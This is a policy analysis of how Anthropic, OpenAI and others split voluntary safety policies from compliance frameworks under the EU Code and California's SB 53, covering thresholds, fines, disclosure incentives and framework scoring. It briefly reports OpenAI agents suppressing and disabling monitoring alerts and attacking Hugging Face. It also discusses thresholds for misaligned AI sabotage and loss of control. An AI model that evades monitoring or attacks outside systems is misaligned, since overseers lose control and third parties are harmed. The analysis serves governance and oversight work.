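Anthropic's two texts cover different dangers. The compliance framework, as the Future of Life Institute describes it, deals with cyber offence, with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, with sabotage and loss of control and, since March 2026, with harmful manipulation. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for four other things:

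- AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons;
- AI that can replace the scarce experts needed to design new ones;
- misaligned AI that has access to sensitive systems and could sabotage them;
- AI that automates research in fields such as energy, weapons or AI itself.

Anthropic's own policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI found that the February rewrite had removed its references to cyber operations, along with radiological and nuclear risks. The policy gives no reason for this, but in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* they suggest the company may now think these risks are unlikely to end in catastrophe. Yet Anthropic's models became notorious for hacking in 2026, after its Mythos model found thousands of unknown software flaws. Only the compliance framework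 has capability tiers for cyberattacks, so anyone who skipped it as paperwork would miss them.

Automated research has its own threshold in Anthropic's voluntary policy, but it isn't a separate category in the Institute's list for the compliance framework. The policy defines this threshold more precisely than any other. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly the main reason. The policy also links the threshold to some of the company's most ambitious plans, including logging and analysing all critical AI development work.

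OpenAI's two documents are more alike. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and treats nuclear and radiological risks and long-range autonomy as subjects for research. In the compliance framework, it reorganises this material under the Code's four headings and puts self-improvement under loss of control. The compliance framework's definition of loss of control first repeats the European Code's definition, then adds language from California law about conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

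Both companies also set a lower threshold for harm in their compliance frameworks, which use California's figures of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework focuses on thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and Anthropic's voluntary policy focuses on existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. If a model helped to cause a chemical attack that killed 200 people, the attack would count under both compliance frameworks but probably fall below the threshold in both voluntary policies.

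A low threshold matters only if reaching it triggers some action. For biological and cyber risks, OpenAI's second and third compliance tiers closely follow the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels. A tier 2 model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A tier 3 model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do all the work itself when connected to laboratory equipment.

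Under OpenAI's voluntary policy, a High rating requires security controls and safeguards against misuse, and a Critical rating requires a halt to development, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). In the compliance framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it doesn't specify safeguards for each tier. The Code requires a developer's full framework to do so, which means the AI Office may have more detail than the public.

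The compliance framework covers models that meet the legal definitions, which depend partly on computing power. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework's coverage does not depend on computing power, so it could apply to a small model that learned dangerous skills from a larger one even if the compliance framework did not.

OpenAI applies the compliance framework to models it has released, but only "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk is that a model evades human oversight. Anthropic's voluntary policy seems to reach further. Its Risk Reports, published every three to six months, must always cover models that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. They must also cover any other internal model that Anthropic itself decides adds significant risk beyond its public ones.

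The final decision-maker at OpenAI is the hardest to identify from the compliance text. The company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, makes recommendations, and the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversees systemic risk for European purposes. The legal department runs the process for updating the document. For more on release decisions, OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework. Who makes the final decision matters because the Future of Life Institute's index recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override the advisory group. It isn't clear whether referring to the appendix makes it enforceable by California.

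Anthropic is more specific in its voluntary policy. A Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance, and staff can report suspected violations anonymously. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that it adds little risk to what competitors already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, must approve the Risk Report.

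### A worked example: harmful manipulation

The effect of Europe's manipulation category is fairly easy to trace, because the Code includes it and California's definition of catastrophic risk does not. Anthropic left manipulation out of the compliance framework it published for SB 53, then added it three months later. By July 2026 Anthropic listed manipulation among the risks in that framework but not among the thresholds in its voluntary policy, though it says it studies election integrity separately. In June the company had also proposed a law, Anthropic (2026), that would require developers to test for four kinds of risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists them as biological weapons, cyber, loss of control and automated AI research.

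Other developers mostly fit the pattern. Google signed the Code and has the category, though the Future of Life Institute called its threshold for that category exploratory in 2025. Meta didn't sign and doesn't have the category. xAI is an exception because it signed the safety chapter but organises its framework around malicious use and loss of control.

OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first Preparedness Framework and dropped it from the second. Its later compliance framework includes manipulation, a similar category, because the law requires it. Under the second Preparedness Framework, a risk must meet five criteria before OpenAI tracks it. One is a causal pathway to severe harm, which again means thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and the harm from a manipulated election is difficult to measure in either.

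OpenAI's compliance framework defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, and its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. The Code's definition also covers distorting people's beliefs and targeting important decision-makers. A model that persuaded a single finance minister to adopt a ruinous policy would clearly meet the Code's definition, but less clearly meet OpenAI's.

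OpenAI then says that it estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three risks, but is still in the early stages of developing an approach for manipulation. The other three risks each have a table with three tiers. Manipulation has a short paragraph in which OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and says "this risk tier" may change substantially, although it lists no tier. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing the model beforehand.

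This argument has some merit. An influence operation needs accounts, an audience and money as well as persuasive text. A company that monitors how people use its model may notice forty accounts pushing the same story, which a test before release can't reveal. OpenAI regularly publishes reports on malicious uses it has disrupted, which shows that it does monitor use.

But monitoring begins too late to affect the decision to release a model. It also misses much of what happens to a text after a user copies it elsewhere. As the AI Office said in July, studies of how people use a model can't replace tests before release.

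Partial tests are possible. For example, a company could say that a model reaches tier 2 if, in a trial with 2,000 volunteers, talking to it shifts opinions on an unfamiliar policy twice as much as reading a leaflet by professional campaigners. The trial wouldn't measure how the model would affect an election, where people hear from many sides for months, but it could justify closer monitoring or limits on political use before release. Such a threshold would be crude, but OpenAI published its tiers for loss of control even though they are also mostly exploratory.

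In the public text, the regulator's category added a definition and an admission that the company doesn't yet know how to assess the risk. The admission is useful because readers of the Preparedness Framework alone couldn't tell whether OpenAI had examined manipulation and found little, or hadn't worked out how to examine it. But the category didn't add a result that could stop or delay a release. The AI Office may have the tiers that the Code requires in the full framework. If it doesn't, they are an obvious thing to ask about.

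### METR's ready-made wording

A developer that wants a separate compliance framework can start from an example by METR, which first proposed policies of this kind in 2023. METR wrote the example for an imaginary company and put it in the public domain. The earliest version, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, followed the third draft of the European Code and was available in English, French and Chinese. METR updated it in August 2025 for the final Code, and again in November to cover SB 53.

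The November version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* includes a key showing which legal requirement, if any, each passage addresses. The key has four categories: the Code's main requirements for a framework, the Code's requirement for a general description of processes, SB 53, and material that none of these directly requires, such as example methods and best practices. Because of SB 53, the November version also has a section on "internal use risk reports" that wasn't in the August version.

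Some passages are ready to use, while others are prompts for the developer to complete. METR's imaginary developer promises to run quick tests each time the effective computing power behind a model doubles, and in a bracketed note METR tells the real developer to justify the trigger points it chose. In the August version, one cyber tier begins when a model can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. METR says developers can choose other tiers but warns that the safeguards it lists may not be sufficient for them.

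METR's warnings about its example text became stronger. In August it said only that the text didn't necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework. By November it said that it did not believe the text was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels, and that it wouldn't recommend the text if regulation didn't require such a text. The Code requires both a state-of-the-art framework and acceptable risk, so a company that copied the example without improving it would have a framework that, in METR's opinion, meets neither requirement.

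Blaming METR for that would be unfair. An example with blanks, written for an imaginary company, can't make models safe, and its key could help developers see where the law leaves them free to write something better. The danger is that companies will just copy the example, as with the FDA's seafood guide.

METR doesn't name any developer that has used its wording, and comparing texts can't easily identify one. OpenAI's definition of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk matches METR's almost word for word, but both take it from the Code. Passages METR wrote itself would be better evidence of borrowing, but OpenAI's document lacks the two easiest to recognise. It doesn't use the eight-hour hacking threshold, and it ties its quick tests to model updates or signs of changed risk rather than to a doubling of computing power. OpenAI credits METR for the original idea of responsible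 scaling policies, but not for this text.

### Candour or cover?

A company could have good reasons to keep its own policy separate from the one its lawyers draft for the regulator. Suppose Anthropic concluded that AI companies together were creating an unacceptable risk, but that it should carry on because less careful firms would take the lead if it stopped alone. Its Risk Reports could include that conclusion, because they assess both the overall risk and Anthropic's contribution to it. Under the Code, Anthropic would also have to find the risk from its own model acceptable. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, but a lawyer who had to fit both into one enforceable document would probably cut the statement that the collective risk is unacceptable.

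The history of the voluntary policy supports this argument. As Williams and Freund explain, the old version required Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards, or pause, once it declared that a model had reached a higher threshold. This gave it an incentive not to make that declaration. Legal penalties would strengthen this incentive, as capital rules did for the German banks.

The protection is limited because the AI Office can read a Risk Report like anyone else and ask how it fits with the company's Model Report. Williams and Freund welcome the reports and prefer honesty about a company's constraints to promises it won't keep. They also point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

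Nolan argues the opposite, that the two-track structure may become "a place to hide". A company can keep its ambitious language in a policy that it may trim whenever it likes, and put the legal minimum in the document that binds it. OpenAI's public texts give her some support. Its voluntary policy sets out the consequences of reaching a level and the details of who decides, while its compliance framework makes general promises. But a company can also be vague about who decides in a single policy. Google has only one document, and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of Google's policy, criticises its thin governance section and excessive reliance on internal judgement.

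Nolan's account also fits Anthropic poorly in one respect, because the law has made the company's binding document broader than its voluntary one. Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks and manipulation, which have no threshold in the voluntary policy. SB 53's penalty for materially false statements about catastrophic risk could also apply to voluntary policies. But the law wouldn't penalize a company merely for failing to follow such a policy, because the duty to comply applies to the framework it publishes under SB 53. Limiting liability is an obvious motive for keeping two policies, though neither company gives it as a reason.

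Convenience is probably part of the reason. The laws have their own definitions, computing thresholds and deadlines, and they apply to particular legal entities, which is why OpenAI's document names its Irish subsidiary. Researchers who want a readable policy on biological weapons have little reason to include all that. Some companies would write a second document even if they had nothing to hide and nothing especially candid to protect.

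### What would settle it

The AI Office could get the most direct evidence by requesting the records behind a company's decision to delay or change a release. If staff argued about the thresholds in the voluntary policy, and somebody completed the compliance assessment a week after the decision, the compliance framework failed the use test. If the same analysis went into both documents before the decision, having two documents did little harm.

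The AI Office could also compare Anthropic's public Risk Report on a model with the confidential Model Report on the same model, and look for admissions that appear in only one. Williams and Freund think the information in the Risk Reports is broadly consistent with what the Code and SB 53 expect companies to report to officials, so the two should be comparable. If the company admits more in the Risk Report, the voluntary policy is protecting candour but leaving the regulator less informed, whereas if it admits more in the Model Report, the public is less informed. The case for keeping separate policies would be weaker if the Risk Reports became blander now that the AI Office can impose fines, because the separation is supposed to prevent that.

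Outsiders can watch whether commitments move between a developer's voluntary policy and its compliance framework. Automated research is a good test case because Anthropic's voluntary policy has a detailed threshold for it, and the company wants a law that makes developers test for it. If Anthropic never adds the threshold to its compliance framework, that would suggest it prefers to keep the commitment where nobody can enforce it.

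Comparing companies will be less conclusive. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's panel gave Anthropic a B− for its safety frameworks, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, so the two companies that split their policies did better than the most similar one that didn't. But Anthropic and OpenAI may already have been ahead. A fair test would compare each company's grades before and after the split, but two companies are too few to separate the effect of a second document from that of other changes that year.

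## Do penalties and publication make developers say less?

A developer that must keep every promise in its safety framework can avoid breaking one by not making it. If companies respond that way, SB 53 could make their documents emptier. The argument runs as follows:

1. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, and breaking its own framework is a violation.
2. The developer writes the framework, so it decides what it can later break.
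3. A developer that fears fines will therefore promise less, or choose words that nobody can prove it broke.

Developers control most of the wording. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that AI laboratories define what safety means, judge whether they meet their own standards and interpret the results. SB 53 sets a minimum of ten topics, but nobody yet knows how little description is enough. Ziosi et al. list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make.

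### What counts as a violation

Under the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer can incur a penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its framework. Only the attorney general can sue, and the size of the penalty depends on how serious the violation is.

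The text has no rule for counting violations. Suppose a developer promises to test a model every month and skips six months. That could be one violation or six, so the maximum fine could be $1 million or $6 million. A developer that promised only "regular" testing might not have committed a violation by skipping the same six months.

A developer may also change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This weakens the argument, because a company can make a precise promise and withdraw it before breaking it. The option to withdraw also makes the promise less useful to anyone relying on it.

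The ban on false statements exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that honestly judged a risk to be low, and turned out to be wrong, should not be penalized. The law has no similar exemption for breaking a framework, so developers have more reason to be vague about what they will do than about what they have found.

### Does a million dollars matter?

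An earlier version of SB 53 allowed fines of up to $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis of the late amendments. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have capped fines at 10% of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that took $300 million of computing to train, the limits would have been $30 million and $90 million.

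The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which the smallest company that counts as a large developer under the law takes in about every 18 hours. Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI has spent more than $500,000 a day reviewing what its agents did during training and testing. The maximum fine would pay for less than two days of that review.

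The expected fine is smaller still. If a company thinks it has a 10% chance of breaking a promise, and the state has a 20% chance of proving a breach, the expected fine is at most $20,000. A large developer would not change how it builds models to save that amount.

A small expected fine might still make a developer's wording vaguer, because a lawyer can replace "within 30 days" with "promptly" in a few seconds. Lawyers writing on Mondaq advise companies to have their general counsel review frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. If nobody else in the company argues for the precise wording, even a small expected fine is enough to get it removed. The outcome depends on whether the company gains anything from being precise, for example by reassuring customers or keeping researchers who would object to an empty document.

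Enforcement is also uncertain. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on press reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions. The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta has since been building his office's AI expertise. That makes enforcement more likely, but it doesn't give the state routine access to developers' records.

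### The first dispute over a promise

The first public accusation came about six weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and rated its cybersecurity risk as high. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that the release lacked the extra safeguards OpenAI's framework required for such a model, to stop it from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research.

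Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI denied any violation. The company said the wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this reading in the report it published with the model. OpenAI believed the model lacked that autonomy but acknowledged having no definitive test for it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and thought they weren't ambiguous.

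The dispute shows why a company might want unclear wording. If the framework had stated the condition plainly, it would have been easy to tell whether OpenAI had followed it. The attorney general's office wouldn't say whether it was investigating, so outsiders don't know whether OpenAI's defence worked.

Less than four months later, OpenAI published the separate compliance framework that makes mostly general promises. The timing fits the liability argument, but OpenAI also had European duties to meet and may have planned the document before the dispute.

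A broader comparison does not support the argument. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced changes to commitments in developers' frameworks and found that 78% of the changes in revisions completed before SB 53 took effect weakened or removed commitments, compared with 72% in later revisions. The comparison covers only three revisions before that date and five after it, too few to show the law's effect. Some companies may also have revised early because they knew the law was coming.

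### When candour becomes evidence

Developers who speak openly face legal risks beyond SB 53's fine. On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the state is seeking a penalty of $2,500 per violation.

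Penalties for 400 such violations would add up to one maximum fine under SB 53, and courts may count a great many violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each misleading communication. Bonta also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

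The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it kept its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. A company therefore can't protect itself from lawsuits just by saying less in its compliance framework, because a reassuring blog post may also lead to one.

Bonta also uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it. In October the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at another developer could reasonably conclude that publishing such findings helps future plaintiffs.

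There is evidence of this effect in computer security. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that companies suppress the findings of investigations into cyberattacks to avoid creating evidence of negligence. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods drew on more than 60 interviews with people who handle such attacks. They found that lawyers limited who could see investigators' conclusions, and sometimes had investigators leave out recommendations or write no report. The fear of lawsuits affected what the companies themselves learned as well as what they told outsiders.

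OpenAI's conduct doesn't fit that pattern neatly, because it published both damaging findings despite the threat of a lawsuit, after Bonta had announced his investigation in September. By then the attack was public and other companies were affected, so silence also carried risks. A developer that finds a hazard nobody else knows about is under much less pressure to disclose it. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) also reports a complaint from Bonta's office that the company had not answered its detailed questions.

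Developers might also say less without any law. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it argued that without the bill, competition could give laboratories more and more reason to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Anthropic stood to gain from the bill, since it already did most of what the bill required and its competitors would now have to do the same. But its argument is sound, so disclosure under the law should be compared with what competing companies would publish in a few years' time without it, which may be less than they published in 2025.

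### What happened to companies' risk statements

Since late 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has required most listed companies to describe their main risks in their annual reports. Companies write these "risk factors" themselves, and investors can sue over misleading ones. Researchers can compare thousands of them and see how share prices responded.

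Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017) found that the median annual report grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013. Reports also became more repetitive and less specific, and contained more boilerplate. The researchers used software to sort the text into 150 topics and found that three accounted for virtually all of the growth: risk factors, internal controls and the valuation of assets at market prices. New rules explained most of the increase.

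Yet the statements were informative. Campbell and colleagues (2014) counted words about different kinds of risk, such as lawsuits and taxes, in statements from the first few years of the requirement. Companies that faced more risk wrote more about it, and those with a particular kind of risk gave that kind more space. The statements were also related to later market measures of the companies' risk, which suggests that investors used them.

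Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) measured how specific the risk factors in companies' annual reports were by counting names, places, dates, percentages and sums of money as a share of all words. Share prices reacted more strongly to reports with more specific risk factors, and analysts were better at judging those companies' risks. Specific wording may not have caused these differences, because a company with more news may also have more names and figures to report.

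These results are compatible because a report can be mostly boilerplate and still inform investors. If nine sentences in ten are the same in every company's report, investors can still learn from the tenth, and they can pay analysts to find it. AI risk reports have far fewer professional readers, so the same amount of boilerplate could leave more of the useful information unnoticed.

Lawsuits push companies' risk statements in a different direction from SB 53's fines. A 1995 law gives American companies some protection from lawsuits over their forecasts if they include meaningful warnings, so mentioning a risk is safer than leaving it out. In *Carrot or Stick?* (2016), Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard found that before the SEC made risk factor disclosure compulsory, companies more exposed to lawsuits disclosed more risks, updated the wording more and wrote more readably. Other companies caught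 up once everyone had to disclose. But the most exposed companies' statements were more informative about their risks only while disclosure was voluntary.

Liability can make firms say more when saying more protects them. Naming a danger protects an AI developer because nobody can then accuse it of hiding the danger, but a precise promise about how it will respond exposes it to a fine. If both pressures work as expected, developers' documents will contain long lists of dangers and few firm commitments.

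### Risk reports from large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act is closer in subject. It requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess each year how their services contribute to risks such as illegal content, harm to children and manipulation of elections. An outside auditor checks whether they comply, and regulators can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The platforms send the full assessment to the Commission and publish a version of it.

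Most of the first public versions appeared in November 2024, although many platforms had done their first assessments in 2023. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a group of European campaign organisations, reviewed them in *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports under the EU Digital Services Act* (2025). It found that platforms concentrated on what users post and paid too little attention to risks from their own design, such as those from the systems that choose what people see. It also found that the reports gave little data to show that the platforms' safeguards worked. The group wants stricter regulation of platforms, but readers can check both criticisms against the reports.

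Platforms may remove confidential business information from the public version of a report, along with anything that would weaken the security of their services, undermine public security or harm users. They must give the regulator their reasons. These grounds are sensible, but the removals make the public version hard to judge. If it has no figure for how often a safeguard fails, readers without the full report can't tell whether the platform removed the figure or never measured it.

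The campaigners' complaint about design suggests that companies were avoiding self-criticism as well as protecting secrets. Unlike harmful posts, a harmful recommendation system is hard for a platform to describe without criticising itself. A developer that writes at length about malicious users and little about its own monitoring would be avoiding self-criticism in the same way.

### Who should read what?

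A developer may withhold information because it would help attackers, help competitors, or cause trouble for the company. Confidential reporting to a regulator addresses the first two concerns fairly well, but it may not address the third, because the regulator may be a source of that trouble.

| | Who reads it | What a developer can more easily admit | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public**, such as California's transparency reports | Anyone, including customers, rivals, attackers and people considering a lawsuit | Results that are favourable or already known | The company removes or blurs anything damaging |
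| **Confidential**, such as California's summaries on internal use | A few officials | Weak safeguards, unreleased models and unpatched flaws | Officials lack the time or skill to challenge it, and nobody else can |
| **Two-tier**, such as the EU's Model Reports | The regulator reads the full version and the public reads a summary | Details go in the full version and general conclusions in the summary | The summary may leave out what the full version admits |

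California's lawmakers moved risk assessments for internal models out of public view late in SB 53's passage. The summaries that developers send to the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office must limit access to staff who need them. But SB 53 doesn't expressly stop the state from using a damaging summary in a lawsuit. A developer worried about attackers can therefore be franker in a confidential summary, but it may still hold back if it fears a lawsuit from the attorney general.

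Confidentiality isn't enough to make risk assessments independent. Some Swedish insurers copied the standard formula into their Own Risk and Solvency Assessments (ORSAs), even though they were writing for their supervisor and had little to fear from competitors or the press.

A developer that redacts a public document in California must keep the unredacted original for five years but doesn't have to send it to anyone, so possibly nobody outside the company will read the redacted text unless the state demands it. In Europe, an official receives the text that the public can't see.

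Security justifies withholding some things, such as the questions in a biological weapons test or a working method for getting past a filter. Trade secrecy can cover training methods and plans for unreleased models. Neither reason usually justifies withholding the threshold a company set, when it set it, or whether the model crossed it. A developer can publish "the model gave usable help on 3 of 40 tasks" without publishing the tasks. Withholding the score is sometimes justified, because an attacker might learn from a high score which model is worth stealing. In that case, the developer can send the score to the regulator and say publicly that it has done so.

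### Would a safe harbour help?

A safe harbour reduces or removes the penalty for a company that reports its own violation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes one for developers that find a violation through systematic auditing, disclose it promptly and correct it. Certain serious violations and cases of bad faith don't qualify.

A safe harbour that discounts fines for self-reported violations works poorly if the discount is too small or nobody is looking for violations. Suppose a company discovers that it has broken its framework, faces a $1 million fine, and thinks the state has a 10% chance of finding out. Its expected fine is $100,000 if it stays silent and $250,000 if it reports and gets a 75% discount, so it will stay silent. It would report only if the discount were more than 90%, or if the chance of detection rose above 25% with the same discount.

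In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that American industrial facilities were more likely to report their own violations of environmental law if they had recently faced enforcement, and also if the government offered them immunity from prosecution for what they reported. AI developers have much less experience of inspection, so leniency alone would probably do less to encourage them to report.

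A company could abuse a safe harbour by admitting minor breaches to gain a reputation for honesty while hiding a major one. It might also break a rule deliberately and plan to report the breach afterwards. The exclusion for bad faith is meant for such cases, but bad faith is difficult to prove. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also warns against a cruder form of safe harbour, blanket immunity for any company certified as meeting a standard, because it would displace liability insurance.

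A safe harbour in SB 53 would leave developers with much of their legal risk, because the law's duties add to those in other laws. Bonta could still bring a case like the one against OpenAI. Legislators could extend the protection to such cases, but that could leave the public or a company like Hugging Face with no remedy for real harm. As a compromise, they could waive the fine for the violation but keep the developer liable for any damage it caused.

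*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that companies voluntarily and anonymously report incidents to a government database, so that others can learn from a failure without knowing whose it was. Anonymity would be hard to preserve because there are so few large developers. Readers would immediately recognize OpenAI in an account of several hundred agents attacking a platform for AI models. Near misses and smaller faults would be easier to keep anonymous, and developers probably have many more of those.

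### False statements and employees who know better

A ban on false statements can also encourage silence. In comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a reader argued that a company can reduce its legal risk under the ban by not discussing catastrophic risk. The reply was that SB 53 also requires developers to publish assessments, so they can't stay silent. That is true of transparency reports, but companies can still avoid the subject in interviews and blog posts. The ban probably does more good than harm in required reports, though that depends largely on how much detail California demands.

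Someone also has to notice that a statement is false, and often only employees can. SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible managers about a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the employee who made the report monthly, and share the reports with directors quarterly. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

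These protections have gaps. They cover employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who notices a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, although developers use outside testers. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) notes that whistleblowers can obtain only court orders and legal fees under SB 53, which may not make up for a lost career, though the act leaves other legal remedies open. CSIS found no whistleblower protection in New York's RAISE Act.

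Employees are most useful for checking factual statements. Some of the staff will know, for example, if a report describes two months of testing that actually took two afternoons. They can't as easily report a company for breaking a vague commitment to take "appropriate measures". Better protection for whistleblowers also makes the state more likely to learn of broken promises, which gives cautious companies another reason to avoid precise ones. Whistleblower protection therefore works best when the state also sets a minimum level of detail for frameworks, so that vague wording is itself a violation.

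## How much do published safety frameworks commit a developer to, and can a reader see when they change?

A state needs to know how much detail safety frameworks contain now before it can set a minimum. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of the twelve developers that had published one after the Seoul summit, using a standard taken from older industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

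### How the scores work

The researchers worked at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They wrote 65 criteria, each with a checklist. One criterion is whether a developer states the most harm it is willing to accept from each kind of risk, for example as a number of deaths from biological weapons or a sum of money lost to cyberattacks. A framework that never mentions the subject scores 0%, and one that barely mentions it scores 10%. The higher scores are 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%, depending mostly on how much detail the developer gives. A commitment worded as "we will" scores higher than one worded as "we may consider".

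The criteria fall into four groups, which count equally towards the total. Within each group, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they thought more important.

| Part of the framework | What the criteria ask about | Median score | Score for matching the best developer on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Which risks the developer looks for, and how it would find new ones | 16% | 47% |
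| Risk analysis | How much risk it accepts, and which test results would show too much | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards, security and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | Who decides, who can object and who checks | 20% | 75% |

The last column averages 54%, so a developer could score three times the median by adopting practices its competitors had already written down. The gap is widest in governance, where developers could borrow from industries that have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades. Yet seven of the twelve developers scored zero on internal audit, and only G42, from the United Arab Emirates, described a formal management committee for risk.

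Stelling and colleagues think the methods for risk analysis may not exist yet. No developer stated the risk it would accept as a level of harm combined with a probability. OpenAI defined severe harm, but didn't say what probability of it would be too high. No developer set a measurable standard for its safeguards either, such as a limit on how often attackers get past them.

Nine of the twelve also scored zero on having a process to find kinds of risk that nobody has named yet, and the other three scored 10%. OpenAI had done better in its first Preparedness Framework, which promised a "dedicated workstream" for new categories of risk and said that its own list was almost certainly incomplete. So developers were already sticking to familiar lists of risks before any regulator gave them one, and the EU Code requires a wider search that most frameworks lacked.

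### What discretionary wording looks like

Some of the low scores come from wording that lets a developer do as it likes. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks were "material and unjustifiable". OpenAI described "potential safeguards" for models with a High rating without committing to any of them. Anthropic promised only to develop plans for auditing its security.

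In one version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind wrote that it would update its safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough, after adversarial testing and as its view of the threats changed. In the next version, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". If outside researchers found a way around Google's safeguards and Google didn't update its safety case, they could accuse Google of breaking a commitment under the old wording. Under the new wording, Google could answer that it didn't think an update was necessary.

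Developers have some excuse for keeping their commitments flexible. They are planning for models that don't exist yet, with safeguards that may not work, and a firm promise made too early could commit them to the wrong measure. Stelling and colleagues accept that argument if the purpose of a framework is to help a company learn how to manage risk. If the purpose is to let outsiders hold the company to account, flexibility is a defect, because nobody can say in advance what the company will do or prove afterwards that it failed to do it. They conclude that the frameworks they read are better suited to internal learning than to outside accountability, which the EU and California now want frameworks to provide.

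The scores measure documents, which may not match what a company does. xAI, for example, had promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without publishing a model card. A careful company will score badly if it writes little, and writing a lot can earn a careless one a good score. The criteria mostly check whether a process exists, not how good it is, so a developer can earn marks for a clear threshold that is far too high. SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. The study discloses this and gives a quotation and a reason for each of its 780 scores, so readers can check whether G42's were generous.

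### Does one list of criteria reward standard answers?

A developer could reach 54% by copying the best passage on each subject from other companies' frameworks, without changing anything it does. If all twelve did this, the median would triple, the documents would be almost identical, and readers would know less about how the companies differ. Stelling and colleagues say that closing the gap could make models substantially safer if better frameworks are associated with lower risk. That association is least likely to hold for a company that writes its framework to improve its score.

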